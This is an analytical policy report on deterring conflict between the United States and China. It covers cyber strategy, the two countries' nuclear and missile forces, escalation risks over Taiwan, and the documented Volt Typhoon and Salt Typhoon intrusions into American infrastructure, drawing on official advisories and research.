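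Iran gave the new strategy an early test. The White House published its warning in the first week of the American and Israeli war with Iran, which began in late February. Iranian hackers attacked American water utilities in July anyway, and in September they reportedly extended the campaign to electricity and telecommunications networks, according to Adam Segal and Ferren. Iran was already under attack, so it had less to gain by holding back. A country that cannot match American conventional forces also has strong reasons to retaliate through cyberspace, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's Cyber Strategy Falls Short on China, Iran* points out. American threats should deter Beijing more effectively before a war than they deterred Tehran during one, but much of that advantage would disappear once Chinese and American forces were fighting.

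In August 2026 the White House also authorized private cyber firms to strike foreign targets, as Tucker reported in *As warfare becomes engineering, the era of the digital mercenary dawns* (2026). In March the Congressional Research Service had listed questions that policymakers would have to answer about such a policy, including who vets the companies, who approves their targets and who is liable if something goes wrong. Private attackers could add to the government's limited supply of hackers, but they could also make it harder to stop attacks during a crisis or to convince Beijing that a company had acted without orders.

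The Pentagon was meanwhile writing its own strategy to replace the one from 2023. Sutton told Congress in April that the aim was to build the most capable and lethal cyber force in the world. DiMolfetta reported in *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* (2026) that on September 2 officials expected to publish it as soon as the following week. They had said it would emphasize offensive operations, AI and closer ties with industry. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has published it since. Otto's account of Sutton's speech on September 22 does not mention a new strategy.

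### Is China deterred?

In written answers to senators before his confirmation hearing in January 2026, Rudd said that Beijing knows it would face "an overwhelming response" if it launched a catastrophic peacetime cyberattack on American infrastructure (The Washington Times, 2026). He added that strong defenses alone would not be enough to deter adversaries.

The answer covers only catastrophic attacks in peacetime, so it leaves out hidden access, small outages and attacks after fighting has begun. Senators also asked Rudd about Chinese cyberattacks before and during an operation against Taiwan. His reply, in *Advance Policy Questions for Lieutenant General Joshua M. Rudd, USA*, discusses China's investment in technology and its theft of intellectual property but does not mention Taiwan.

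Three months later, Sutton (2026) described the "undeterred nature" of China's efforts in cyberspace in written testimony, *Statement of Ms. Katherine Sutton*. This is consistent with Rudd's position, because Sutton was writing about China's continued intrusions and Rudd about a catastrophic attack. China can keep breaking into a power company and still be deterred from shutting it down.

American policy looks much clearer when we separate the things China might do.

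| Chinese action | Public American position | What Washington has done |
|---|---|---|
| Spying on American networks | Promises to expose spies and impose costs | Exposure, indictments and some sanctions |
| Keeping hidden access to infrastructure | Unacceptable, but with no stated penalty | Warnings, advice to companies and removal of some intruders |
| Catastrophic attack in peacetime | An "overwhelming response" | Untested |
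| Attack on ports or power during a war over Taiwan | General warnings | Untested |

The American threat is clearest for a catastrophic attack in peacetime, which Beijing may have the least reason to carry out, and vaguer for the wartime attack that Chinese planners seem most likely to want. Some of this vagueness may be deliberate, because a precise threat would show Beijing how much it could do without being punished and would commit a president to a response that might later look unwise.

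In 2025 a Senate committee proposed requiring the Pentagon to write a strategy for deterring cyber activity against infrastructure, according to DefenseScoop's *Senate panel pushing DOD on strategy to deter Chinese cyber activity*. At a hearing in January 2026, Senator Angus King pressed Rudd on the need to communicate a deterrence policy as well as have one, and Rudd agreed, according to King's office in *King Secures Agreement from National Security Advisor Nominee on Cybersecurity Posture* (2026).

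### Imposing costs

In *Cyber Redlines and China*, Vish (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, argues that Washington should announce a red line and enforce it. Vish accepts that American threats have mostly worked against the worst attacks by states, but argues that they have failed at lower levels of harm that do not justify a war. The proposed line would forbid access to systems that have no value for espionage and could only be useful for hurting civilians. The hackers' presence in such a system would be enough to cross the line, so Washington would not have to prove what they intended.

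The penalties would be proportionate, visible and easy to reverse. For example, the United States could block more Chinese goods made with forced labor, or intercept more sanctioned oil on its way to China. Beijing could end the penalties by withdrawing its hackers, and a coercive threat needs that assurance.

Emily Harding of CSIS told a House subcommittee that Washington should treat cyberattacks by states as low-level warfare instead of "inevitable nuisances". In her view, deterrence has failed partly because nobody has seriously tried it. Joe Lin, who runs a cyberwarfare company and would profit from more offensive work, told the same hearing that American restraint had taught adversaries to keep attacking. The Washington Times reported both arguments.

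The case for imposing penalties is strongest where the United States has responded to repeated intrusions with little more than statements. If the expected penalty is close to zero, continued hacking is not evidence that a larger penalty would fail.

Vish's red line also has problems. Chinese hackers are already inside American networks, so telling them to leave is compellence, which is harder than deterrence. Washington could not confirm that they had all left, and would have to decide whether each newly discovered intruder had broken the rule or had been there before it was set. The access that American hackers reportedly had in Iran and Russia would break the same rule. Beijing might ask for the same promise, and Washington might be unwilling to give it.

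### Defending first

Ferren thinks offensive operations cannot solve the problem. They cannot disable China's hacking apparatus, because if the United States takes down one group's servers, the group moves its work to another provider, and dozens of contractors can replace one that has been exposed. They also cannot frighten Beijing into stopping, because China regards preparing for a war over Taiwan as essential. China crossed earlier red lines against the theft of intellectual property in 2015 and, more recently, against pre-positioning.

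A peacetime disruption campaign also uses up people the military would need in a war. Ferren thinks cyberattacks work best when they support other weapons, and that this takes joint planning and practice. The United States should therefore set minimum security standards for infrastructure, protect the military's logistics and show Chinese planners that an attack would not stop American forces from reaching Taiwan. If Beijing thought an attack could paralyze the American response, it might decide it could seize the island before Washington could react.

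This argument fits the theory of deterrence better than a general call for retaliation does, because stronger defenses weaken China's reason for attacking even if it doubts that the United States would retaliate. But these defenses take a long time to build. Private companies own much of the infrastructure, and Ferren concedes that the administration is unlikely to impose new rules on them. The administration has also cut the staff and budget of the federal agency that helps them. Dakota Cary doubts that some of these organizations could build such defenses within a decade, which is a serious objection if a crisis comes sooner.

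Ferren and Vish both doubt that hacking back would be enough, and both think economic penalties would have more effect. Vish wants Washington to commit to such penalties in advance, while Ferren saw little evidence that American leaders would accept the cost. In their September 2026 report, Ferren and colleagues made four recommendations, calling for better information about intrusions, stronger networks, a rebuilt federal workforce and penalties for hacking. The proposed penalties include sanctions, export controls and offensive operations against Chinese hacking campaigns.

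### Recovering quickly

Resilience means limiting the harm when intruders get past a network's defenses, which usually aim to keep them out or find them. Harding, who wants stronger retaliation, also told Congress that essential systems should be able to recover "in minutes, not days".

In the RAND campaign, much of the blackout's harm came after backup power ran out. Restoring electricity a day sooner, or storing another day of fuel, would have prevented much of that harm, whoever caused the blackout. Neither measure would have required guessing what Chinese leaders were thinking. Spare fuel is also unlikely to look like preparation for an attack, which makes it safer in a crisis than offensive operations.

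In April 2026, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies told a House subcommittee in *Modernizing DHS’s SRMA Role for the Communications and IT Sectors* that the United States appeared to be reducing its investment in cyber defense while China was preparing the battlefield. Utilities also have to fund their own defenses. A water company pays for a backup system every year, even though it may need the system only in a war that never happens.

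The case for retaliation is strongest for an actual attack. Beijing will probably keep seeking access to American infrastructure whatever Washington threatens, and this is the best argument for defense and resilience. A government could sensibly pursue all three, but money and skilled people are limited. The weak record of threats in preventing intrusions is a good reason to spend any additional money on defense and recovery.

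### Would Washington follow through?

Vish's own example of a broken promise is President Biden's 2021 warning to Moscow that the United States would act if Russia continued to shelter ransomware gangs. The threat failed because Washington used its penalties to punish Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, a more important dispute. Ransomware attacks on American infrastructure had surged again by 2023, but the United States did not impose the penalties Biden had threatened.

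In December 2025, the Financial Times reported that the Trump administration had halted plans to sanction China's Ministry of State Security over Salt Typhoon, a campaign of spying on telephone companies. The administration wanted to protect the trade truce that Trump and Xi Jinping had reached that autumn.

This is good evidence that Washington will put up with a great deal of spying to protect trade. It also suggests that Vish's penalties for hidden access would be hard to sustain, because they would endanger the same truce. It is much weaker evidence of how Washington would respond to a blackout that killed Americans. Governments generally tolerate spying, and the United States does a lot of it. When asked about Chinese hacking in a Fox News interview in June 2025, Trump asked whether the interviewer thought Americans didn't do the same to China. He could still react violently to sabotage.

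Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 gave him a chance to state a red line directly to Xi. Vish expected Xi to raise Taiwan and urged Trump to raise the intrusions. If Trump did so in private, as Neuman and Poznansky recommend for coercive messages, outsiders might never learn of it. Four months after the visit, Ferren and colleagues judged that American efforts to deter Chinese cyberattacks had not changed China's behavior, so there is no sign that any warning worked. Silence about hacking at a summit still does not imply permission to attack. The two leaders had other things to bargain over, and a president may save the strongest threats for a crisis.

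### Secret capabilities and a single decision

Public documents reveal little about what American hackers could do to China. The government classifies which networks they have entered, what damage they could cause and how long their access is likely to last. Officials also have reason to emphasize shortages when asking for money and to exaggerate capabilities when trying to deter an enemy. Sutton made both kinds of claim in one speech, saying that the military had built up its capabilities and that it could not meet the demand for them.

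Even after an operation is over, outsiders may not know whether a cyberattack played a part. Trump said that American cyber forces had blacked out much of Caracas during the raid that captured Maduro. Otto reports that experts told CyberScoop hackers may have been involved, but that the physical attacks alone could explain the outages. Chinese intelligence may know more than these experts about what caused them.

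The documents also cannot show what a president would order. Rudd and Sutton promise to provide options, and the president can reject all of them. In a crisis over Taiwan, the choice would depend on how many Americans had been hurt, whether the fleet had already sailed, and what China seemed likely to do next. A president might decide that a threat in a published strategy had become too dangerous to carry out, or might retaliate for something no strategy had mentioned.

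## Nuclear and missile forces on both sides

Outsiders can see silos, submarine piers and bomber bases in satellite photographs, so they know more about each country's nuclear forces than about what its hackers could do to a power grid.

### Counting warheads

Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* that China has about 620 nuclear warheads. They produce the Nuclear Notebook, a regular count by the Federation of American Scientists, a research group. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), in the yearbook of the peace research institute SIPRI, gives the same figure. Kristensen and Korda worked on both estimates, so the agreement adds little support for the figure.

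The US Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) estimates that China's nuclear stockpile stayed in the low 600s through 2024 and projects that it will pass 1,000 warheads by 2030. Kristensen and colleagues can reach 600 from the forces they can see only by assigning up to 160 warheads to new silos, so their estimate relies partly on the Pentagon's.

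The United States has a stockpile of about 3,700 warheads, according to Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025). More than 1,700 of them are deployed, according to SIPRI figures reported in The News' *Nuclear disarmament era in reverse*. China may have deployed about 34 warheads and stores nearly all its others separately from its missiles. Official data on American deployments became scarcer in February 2026, when the New START treaty with Russia expired.

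| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads in the stockpile | About 620 | About 3,700 |
| Warheads deployed | Perhaps 34 | More than 1,700 |
| Launchers for intercontinental missiles | About 475, not all loaded | About 450, with 400 missiles |
| Missile submarines | 6 | 14 |
| Nuclear bombers | About 20, with regional range | About 60, with intercontinental range |

Most of China's new launchers are in three desert silo fields, at Yumen, Hami and Yulin. China began building the fields in 2020, and together they have 320 silos. The silos are roughly three kilometers apart, too far for an attacker to count on destroying two with one warhead.

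It is unclear how many of the silos hold missiles. The Pentagon thinks China has loaded more than 100, but Kristensen and colleagues searched images from several commercial satellite companies and found no widespread loading. Defence Industry Europe's *SIPRI says nuclear-armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals* puts the number in the hundreds and cites SIPRI, although the SIPRI chapter repeats the Pentagon's figure.

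China's submarines add less to its nuclear force than one would expect from their number. They are noisy, and their missiles cannot reach the continental United States from the South China Sea, where the submarines are based. To hit even the northwestern part of the continental United States, they would have to sail north, probably to the Bohai Sea near Beijing.

American replacement programs are running late. The Sentinel missile is at least four years behind schedule and about 81 percent over its original cost, so the Minuteman missiles it is meant to replace will have to stay in service until at least 2050. The delays do not shrink the American force for now.

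### Launch on warning

China's ability to launch on warning depends on how quickly it can detect an attack. The US Department of Defense reports that Chinese satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command center within three to four minutes. A missile from the American Midwest takes about half an hour to reach China. Chinese leaders might therefore have 20 to 25 minutes to check the warning against radar, decide and fire. If the missile came from a submarine in the western Pacific, they might have ten minutes or less.

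The Pentagon thinks China is training to launch its missiles before incoming ones hit. In December 2024 Chinese forces fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training center. In a 2021 exercise that Kristensen and colleagues describe, a battalion learned that an enemy missile would "kill" it in five minutes, and its commander ordered a launch on the spot instead of the usual evacuation. The Chinese account of the exercise did not say whether the battalion's missiles were nuclear.

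China stores its warheads separately from its missiles, which is the best evidence that it does not keep its force ready to launch on warning every day. Xi Jinping also has reasons to distrust the rocket force. He has removed two of its commanders in an anti-corruption campaign, and American intelligence found silo lids that didn't open properly. But a nuclear attack would probably follow weeks of tension, which would give China time to arm its missiles.

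*Launch on warning* (Gorgoń, 2026) argues that China's sensors and chain of command reveal more about the change in its doctrine than its number of warheads does. They show what China could soon do, but the same sensors could also help it disperse mobile launchers before an attack arrives, or guide a future missile defense. China is probably gaining the ability to launch on warning during a crisis, but outsiders cannot tell whether its leaders would choose to do so.

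Some Chinese infrastructure would become very sensitive while China was arming its missiles with nuclear warheads. Special units would have to move the warheads from storage to the missile brigades by road and possibly by rail. If American forces then bombed or hacked the railways to slow troops heading for the Taiwan Strait, Beijing might conclude that they were trying to stop the warheads from reaching the missiles. A power cut that shut down an early-warning radar would be at least as alarming.

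### What makes a second strike assured

A simple formula gives the number of warheads that would arrive in a retaliation:

warheads that can reach the target × share that survive × share that work

China's intercontinental missiles can deliver a little over 400 warheads. If an American first strike destroyed 90 percent of them and 80 percent of the rest worked, about 32 warheads (400 × 0.1 × 0.8) would reach the United States. The last column of the table adds a missile defense that stops nine out of ten incoming warheads.

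| Assumption | Warheads | Share surviving | Arriving without a defense | Arriving despite a 90 percent defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 400 | 0.1 | 32 | 3 |
| A more successful first strike | 400 | 0.05 | 16 | 2 |
| Twice as many warheads | 800 | 0.1 | 64 | 6 |
| Better hiding | 400 | 0.3 | 96 | 10 |
| Launch on warning | 400 | 0.9 | 288 | 29 |

Without a US missile defense, China's ability to retaliate after a US first strike looks assured, even under assumptions unfavorable to China. If only sixteen Chinese warheads survived, they could destroy the centers of America's largest cities, and no president could be sure that a first strike would leave so few. China hides mobile launchers in tunnels across large mountain areas, and Kristensen and colleagues think no attacker could stop all of them from firing.

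The American second-strike force is even more secure. If only a quarter of the 1,700 deployed warheads survived and 80 percent of those worked, about 340 would reach China. More than a quarter would probably survive, because China would struggle to find American submarines at sea.

Golden Dome, the missile shield that President Trump announced in 2025, could make China less confident in its nuclear deterrent. Trump wants it to protect the whole United States, partly with interceptors in space. The Pentagon built the existing shield of 44 ground-based interceptors to stop a small attack by a country like North Korea. If the existing shield fired four interceptors at each warhead, it could engage only 11 of the 32 warheads in the starting case.

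Nobody has shown that a national shield could stop 90 percent of an attack, but Chinese planners have to allow for the possibility. If an average of about three warheads got through, and each succeeded or failed independently, there would be roughly a 4 percent chance that none arrived. A fault shared by many missiles, such as the silo lid problem, would make a complete failure more likely.

If China doubled its arsenal, the number of warheads getting through Golden Dome, the US missile shield, would rise only from three to six, while launching on warning would raise it to 29. Golden Dome therefore gives China more reason to launch on warning, despite the danger of false alarms, than to build more warheads. A shield also works best against the few missiles left after a first strike, so Beijing may see it as preparation for one.

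China can also try to go around missile defenses. In 2021 it tested a weapon that flew about 40,000 kilometers around the world before releasing a glider, which came close to its target. Such a weapon could approach from a direction that American radars do not cover.

### Conventional missiles

Chinese conventional missiles can reach the bases from which the United States would defend Taiwan. The DF-17 and DF-21, with ranges of 1,500 to 2,000 kilometers, can hit bases in Japan. China also has about 300 launchers for the DF-26, which has a range of about 4,000 kilometers and can hit Guam. Guam is American territory, and its roughly 170,000 residents depend on the same power system and port as the bases. Washington might therefore treat a strike there as the first attack on its homeland.

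The Pentagon's 2025 report lists the DF-27, with a range of 5,000 to 8,000 kilometers, among the conventional weapons China has fielded. The Pentagon had previously said only that China might be exploring a conventionally armed intercontinental missile. Erickson (2025), who studies China's military, considers this one of the report's most significant disclosures. At maximum range, a DF-27 launched from northeastern China could reach Alaska, Hawaii and the northwestern corner of the continental United States. A few such missiles could wreck a dry dock or a large substation but could not cause a nationwide blackout.

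Satellites detect the heat of these missiles' rocket motors and radars track their paths, but neither can identify whether they carry nuclear or conventional warheads. American officers would have to judge the attack by the number of missiles and where they were heading. Forty missiles aimed at missile fields and submarine bases might look like an attempt to disarm the United States, but one aimed at a dry dock in Hawaii would not. Washington could wait for the impact because its submarines would survive. Chinese leaders can count on fewer of their forces surviving, so they would find it harder to wait if an American missile of uncertain type were on its way.

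China's DF-26 missile can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, and some analysts think crews can swap them even after the missile is on its launch vehicle. Kristensen and colleagues warn that an opponent might mistake a conventional launch against an American base for a nuclear one and retaliate, or see preparations for the launch and strike first.

### Striking the Chinese mainland

American submarines, ships and bombers can hit mainland China with conventional missiles. The military case for such strikes is that China would otherwise keep using its bases to fire at Guam and Japan and to load invasion ships. But the United States might not have enough weapons for a long campaign. In August 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Out of Ammo* described the American arsenal as too depleted to deter an attack on Taiwan.

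The case against striking the Chinese mainland is that it could lead to nuclear use. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that China has assigned perhaps 100 nuclear warheads to the DF-26 force. If each nuclear launcher has one warhead, about a third of all DF-26 launchers have a nuclear role, and an American raid that destroyed 30 launchers at random would hit about ten nuclear ones. Chinese officials have said privately in the past that China reserves the right to use nuclear weapons if an enemy attacks its nuclear forces with conventional weapons.

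Those losses would not disarm China. The DF-26 is a regional weapon, and the new silo fields are too far inland for American conventional cruise missiles. Limited strikes near the coast would therefore give Beijing little reason to feel the fear of being disarmed that Talmadge describes. A campaign against command centers, early-warning radars and mobile launchers across the country would give it much more reason.

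The Pentagon suggested in 2024 that Beijing might consider a nuclear response to a conventional attack that "approximates the strategic effects of a nuclear strike". An attack that collapsed China's power grid could fit that description. Similarly, an attack on American infrastructure could fall within the circumstances in which the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review said the United States might consider using nuclear weapons.

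RAND researchers studied how to keep a war over Taiwan from going nuclear and concluded that Washington can influence escalation most through its choice of targets. They want American forces to be able to defeat an invasion even if the president allows few or no strikes on the Chinese mainland. This would be difficult because American bases would stay under fire and the military would need many more anti-ship missiles. But an invasion fleet has to cross the strait, where American forces can sink it without hitting the mainland.

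If the president allows some strikes, an airfield or a port opposite Taiwan is a much better target than a regional power grid. Losing the airfield slows the invasion within hours. A blackout would take longer to affect the troops, because they have generators, and in the meantime it could cut power to civilians and nuclear command posts.

### Taiwan's missiles

Taiwan could undo any limit Washington set, because it has its own missiles that can reach the mainland. In its 2004 report on China's military, the Pentagon described Taiwanese advocates of such strikes who apparently hoped that threatening a target like the Three Gorges Dam would deter an attack.

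Threatening to destroy the dam is a poor option for Taiwan. Its conventional warheads would probably not breach such an enormous concrete structure. If they did, the flood could kill a vast number of people, and Beijing might abandon its own restraint, including towards the United States, which it would suspect of helping to aim the missiles. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions also forbids, with narrow exceptions, attacks on dams that would cause severe civilian losses through flooding. Threats against airfields, fuel depots and ports would be more believable, because destroying them would help Taiwan fight off an invasion.

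### What the buildup means for threats to infrastructure

Analysts who agree on the number of Chinese silos disagree about their purpose, and the same silos would serve each of the three purposes they propose. In *China's Nuclear Buildup*, Zhang (2026) argues from Chinese sources that China has always sized its force according to its main adversary rather than seeking parity with the largest arsenals. The US Department of Defense thinks Beijing increasingly wants nuclear weapons to deter American intervention in a conventional war. Erickson (2025) thinks China is seeking more options at many levels of escalation.

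Other physical evidence is also hard to interpret. Zhang (2026), in *China's Uranium Enrichment Expansion*, estimates that China has roughly doubled its uranium enrichment capacity since 2020, probably in part for weapons. This helps show how many warheads China could build, but not when it would use one. The Pentagon thinks China is probably developing weapons with yields below 10 kilotons. They could be meant for limited first use or for a limited response to an enemy's first use, and China's no-first-use pledge allows only the second.

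American forecasts of China's warhead numbers have been both too low and too high. Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, criticizes the Pentagon's record and quotes a senator who complained of its "consistent underestimates". In 2020 the Pentagon expected a stockpile in the low 200s to double within a decade, but it had roughly tripled by 2024. In 1984, however, American intelligence projected that China would have more than 800 warheads by 1994, a number China still has not reached.

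The stability-instability paradox suggests that a larger Chinese nuclear arsenal could make an attack on American infrastructure look safer to Beijing, because Washington would be less able to disarm China. But Washington could still retaliate with conventional missiles or cyberattacks, and a larger nuclear arsenal would do little to protect Chinese power stations from them.

China's nuclear forces are unlikely to remove its need to threaten infrastructure, because nuclear threats alone may not keep the United States out of a war. A nuclear threat over Taiwan is hard to believe while China keeps its no-first-use pledge, and it would not delay a US fleet that sailed anyway, whereas closing a port with a cyberattack would.

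China's nuclear buildup may matter more for American attacks on China. Kristensen and colleagues suggest that a larger and more capable arsenal could make Chinese leaders less worried about losing their second-strike capability and less likely to overreact. An American strike on a power station would then be less dangerous than it is today. But if China came to depend on launch on warning, its leaders would feel safe only if their radars and communications were working and had electricity.

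## Chinese intrusions into American infrastructure

Chinese hackers have broken into organizations that run infrastructure on Guam, which is within range of Chinese missiles. Microsoft disclosed the break-ins on May 24, 2023, and called the hackers Volt Typhoon. The cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand published a joint advisory the same day. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) dates the campaign to mid-2021 and lists victims on Guam and the U.S. mainland, including utilities, shipping and construction firms, and government bodies.

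Microsoft's *Volt Typhoon targets US critical infrastructure with living-off-the-land techniques* describes a group that typically spied. Microsoft judged with "moderate confidence" that the group now wanted the ability to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia during a future crisis.

On February 7, 2024, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps companies defend their networks, joined the National Security Agency, the FBI and allied agencies in issuing a second advisory that went further than the first. According to CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, the American agencies had confirmed break-ins mainly in communications, energy, transportation and water. They saw signs that the hackers had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. They judged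 "with high confidence" that Volt Typhoon was pre-positioning itself to reach and disrupt operational technology.

The agencies drew on their own work inside victims' networks. "High confidence" describes the quality of their evidence, and a judgment made with high confidence can still be wrong. The agencies' judgment covered only the United States. Canada's agency thought the direct threat to Canadian infrastructure was probably lower, and the Australian and New Zealand agencies said only that their countries' infrastructure could be vulnerable.

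### Five years unnoticed

Most security software looks for malicious programs, and Volt Typhoon rarely left any on a victim's computers. The hackers usually got in through a flaw in a router or firewall, stole an administrator's password, and then used the administrator's own tools, a technique called living off the land. In some cases they seem to have avoided using stolen passwords outside working hours. They deleted selected records of their activity, and they connected through hacked routers in homes and small offices so their traffic did not appear to come from China.

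Once inside, the hackers did little except explore the network and make sure they could return. On a Windows network, one file holds every user's scrambled password. The hackers probably copied this file from three of one victim's servers over four years, and they copied it from another victim twice in nine months. Each new copy included any passwords that staff had changed since the previous one.

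Stays of five years suggest that defenders found intruders much more slowly than in the earlier example, where a foothold had a 10 percent chance of discovery each month. At that rate, only about 1 foothold in 550 would last five years. For 1 in 10 to last that long, the monthly chance would have to be below 4 percent. The true rate is unknown because the agencies did not publish how many footholds they found or how many were that old. Defenders have known what to look for since 2023, so access gained today may not last as long.

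### From office computers to pumps

An intruder in a utility's office network can read its email and delay its bills, but usually cannot stop a pump without reaching the operational technology. Nearly all the access that CISA described was to office networks.

In the best-documented case, the hackers spent nine months moving between servers at a water utility. They reached a server next to the control equipment and looked through its list of saved connections, which potentially gave them access to water treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation. At one victim, the hackers entered a control system and could have moved to a second one. The advisory doesn't say whether this was the same utility. Elsewhere they tried manufacturers' default passwords on control equipment and took diagrams of relays and switchgear.

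This is good evidence that the hackers wanted to reach the controls and sometimes could, but much weaker evidence of what an attack would achieve. To cause a lasting failure, the hackers would have to know which commands to send, get past safety equipment, and act before staff could switch to manual operation. Volt Typhoon is not publicly known to have ever tried to switch anything off.

Suppose the hackers have working passwords at 100 utilities on the day Beijing orders an attack. They reach the controls at 30 of them and cause failures at 15. Staff restore service by hand within hours at 10 of those 15, which leaves five lasting outages. These numbers are invented to illustrate how a large number of intrusions could result in a small attack. Five outages in small towns would hardly affect a war, but one of them could matter a great deal if it cut off water and power to a naval base on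 Guam.

Chinese planners face much of the same uncertainty, since they could test their access properly only by causing an outage.

### Takedowns and replacements

The hacked routers that hid Volt Typhoon's traffic formed a botnet, a group of devices that someone else controls remotely. Researchers named it the KV botnet. It included hundreds of American routers, many too old to receive security updates. The FBI and the Justice Department removed the botnet's software from the routers in December 2023 and announced the operation on January 31, 2024, according to AllSides' *US disrupts Chinese hacking campaign targeting critical infrastructure, officials say* (2024).

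The operation deprived the intruders of one way to hide, but it did not remove them from any power company's network. Each victim still had to find the intruders, change its passwords and fix the flaw that had let them in.

Volt Typhoon also had a replacement for the network that was taken down. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) reports on an investigation by Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the telecommunications company Lumen. The investigation found that the hackers had been using the replacement, which the researchers call Silent Train, since late 2023 and relied on it more after the takedown. For each break-in, the hackers link several hacked devices into a chain, connect through it for about four hours on average, and then dismantle it. They can build a new chain in under two minutes. Mike Horka, who led the research, said the system is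 hard to disrupt because "there isn't one network to take down".

American authorities took down another Chinese system in August 2026. The Justice Department (2026) seized the internet domains behind QScan, which searched for vulnerable devices, and QTRouter, which disguised where attacks came from. QTFY, a group employed by a company in Nanjing, built and ran both. QTFY's victims included the Federal Reserve, the Senate and the Department of Energy. *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools* (Greig, 2026) also lists power companies.

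Lumen's *The infrastructure quartermaster* describes the seized platforms as a shared service for several Chinese spying operations. It does not name Volt Typhoon as a customer, so it gives no evidence that the seizures hurt Volt Typhoon. The seizures made the tools inoperable, but the authorities charged nobody. eSecurity Planet's *FBI Seizes Domains Behind China-Linked Hacking Operation* reports that one of Lumen's researchers predicted the group would build new ones.

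| Hidden network | Used by | In use since | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| KV botnet | Volt Typhoon | February 2022 or earlier | FBI cleaned the routers in December 2023 |
| Raptor Train | Flax Typhoon, another Chinese group | May 2020 | US takedown in September 2024 |
| QScan and QTRouter | Several Chinese groups | Unclear; the operator has worked for the Chinese state since at least 2018 | US seized the domains in August 2026 |
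| Silent Train | Volt Typhoon | Late 2023 | Researchers warned hundreds of victims |

In *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting*, Uren (2026) calls this a cycle of discovery, disruption and rebuilding. A sister network of the KV botnet has more than doubled in size since the 2023 takedown. Uren still thinks the takedowns are worthwhile, and Horka's findings give some support for that view. Volt Typhoon now spends considerable effort on staying hidden, and rebuilding chains of routers every day leaves its operators less time to study industrial equipment such as pumps.

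Silent Train also changes the sense in which access is perishable. The hackers discard their route into a network after every visit, so a defender who blocks it barely hinders them. They keep their stolen passwords and their knowledge of how the network works. A utility that knows it should change all its passwords can make the stolen ones worthless in a day, but the hackers will still know the layout of its control room.

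### Preparing an attack or spying

The agencies inferred a plan for disruption partly from what the hackers took. Spies usually take documents, but in the cases known by early 2024, Volt Typhoon took passwords and technical drawings and then stayed quiet, sometimes for years. Espionage is an unlikely reason to keep access to a small water company for that long, because it has few secrets.

The hackers' choice of places fits a plan for war over Taiwan. Some victims were small organizations that served larger ones or important locations. Black Lotus Labs identifies Hawaii, California and Texas as the places the hackers returned to most, and points to the military bases, satellite companies and logistics networks there (Zetter 2026, *Silent Train*). Hawaii is the most telling of the three because it has less than half a percent of the American population but houses the headquarters that would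 direct an American war in the Pacific. About a fifth of Americans live in California and Texas, so hackers with no military purpose would also find many victims there.

American intelligence agencies now describe the purpose of the intrusions with little hedging. Earlier annual threat assessments discussed what China would aim to achieve with a cyberattack if war seemed imminent. The 2025 assessment, as quoted by MeriTalk, refers to China's campaign to "preposition access on critical infrastructure for attacks during crisis or conflict" and identifies the campaign as Volt Typhoon. The 2026 assessment may be more cautious. Montgomery and Yang (2026) complain in *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* that it hedges on specific cyber operations now under way. But they want stronger warnings about China, and softer wording in a public document does not mean that the analysts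 have changed their minds.

Some of the newest evidence suggests spying. Horka told Zetter that the hackers had taken documents about military operations, and he thought they were combining espionage with pre-positioning. The victims that Black Lotus Labs warned include defense contractors, universities that do military research, and organizations involved in satellite operations and sensitive police and military communications. Because these organizations have plenty worth stealing, the argument that there was nothing to steal works for a water company but not for the campaign as a whole.

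Suppose an analyst initially considers spying and sabotage equally likely explanations for an intrusion at a small water company. If saboteurs are nine times as likely as spies to spend months there copying diagrams of control equipment, then finding that the intruders did this raises the probability of sabotage from 50 to 90 percent. The finding does not show whether Beijing wants to delay ships, frighten the public or bargain, because the diagrams would help with all three.

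Further discoveries could help show which of these purposes is most likely. If investigators mostly found the hackers copying staff email and leaving, spying would look more likely. Access concentrated in big cities far from any base would suggest a plan to frighten civilians, or to retaliate in kind if the United States blacked out Chinese cities. Access around ports, railways and Pacific bases, which is closer to what investigators have found, suggests a plan to delay American forces. The hackers' secrecy makes bargaining less likely to be the main purpose, though Beijing could still use the access to bargain later.

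The risk of escalation also depends on which facilities the hackers enter, whatever they intend. *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports, citing sources, that the intrusions have affected Energy Department facilities. The department runs scientific laboratories and sells hydroelectric power, but it also maintains the country's nuclear warheads. An intrusion at a warhead plant would be much easier to mistake for a threat to the nuclear force than one in a dam's billing system.

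### Salt Typhoon

News reports often mention Volt Typhoon together with Salt Typhoon, which is a separate group. DomainTools' *Inside Salt Typhoon* distinguishes Salt Typhoon from other Chinese groups by its focus on telecommunications for long-term electronic spying. The group collected subscriber records and data from the systems that telephone companies use for lawful wiretaps. A foreign intelligence service can use such data to learn who has been talking to whom, and possibly which of its own agents the FBI is watching.

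Official language can make espionage and preparation for sabotage sound alike. In August 2025 CISA and its partners warned that Chinese hackers were seeking long-term access to critical infrastructure around the world. That could describe Volt Typhoon, but the advisory's title says the access fed a global espionage system.

The United States cannot expect to deter spying and sabotage in the same way. It spies too, so a threat to retaliate violently for spying would be much harder to believe than a threat to retaliate for cutting off a city's water. If American officials treat Salt Typhoon's spying as proof that China cannot be deterred, they may give up on a threat that could work against sabotage. Punishing spying as heavily as sabotage would give Beijing less reason to stop at spying.

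The groups' purposes could still overlap. A group that controls a telephone company's routers to listen to calls may also be able to shut the routers down. Peacetime disclosures give officials a record of how each group normally behaves, which makes Washington a little less likely to misread an intrusion during a crisis.
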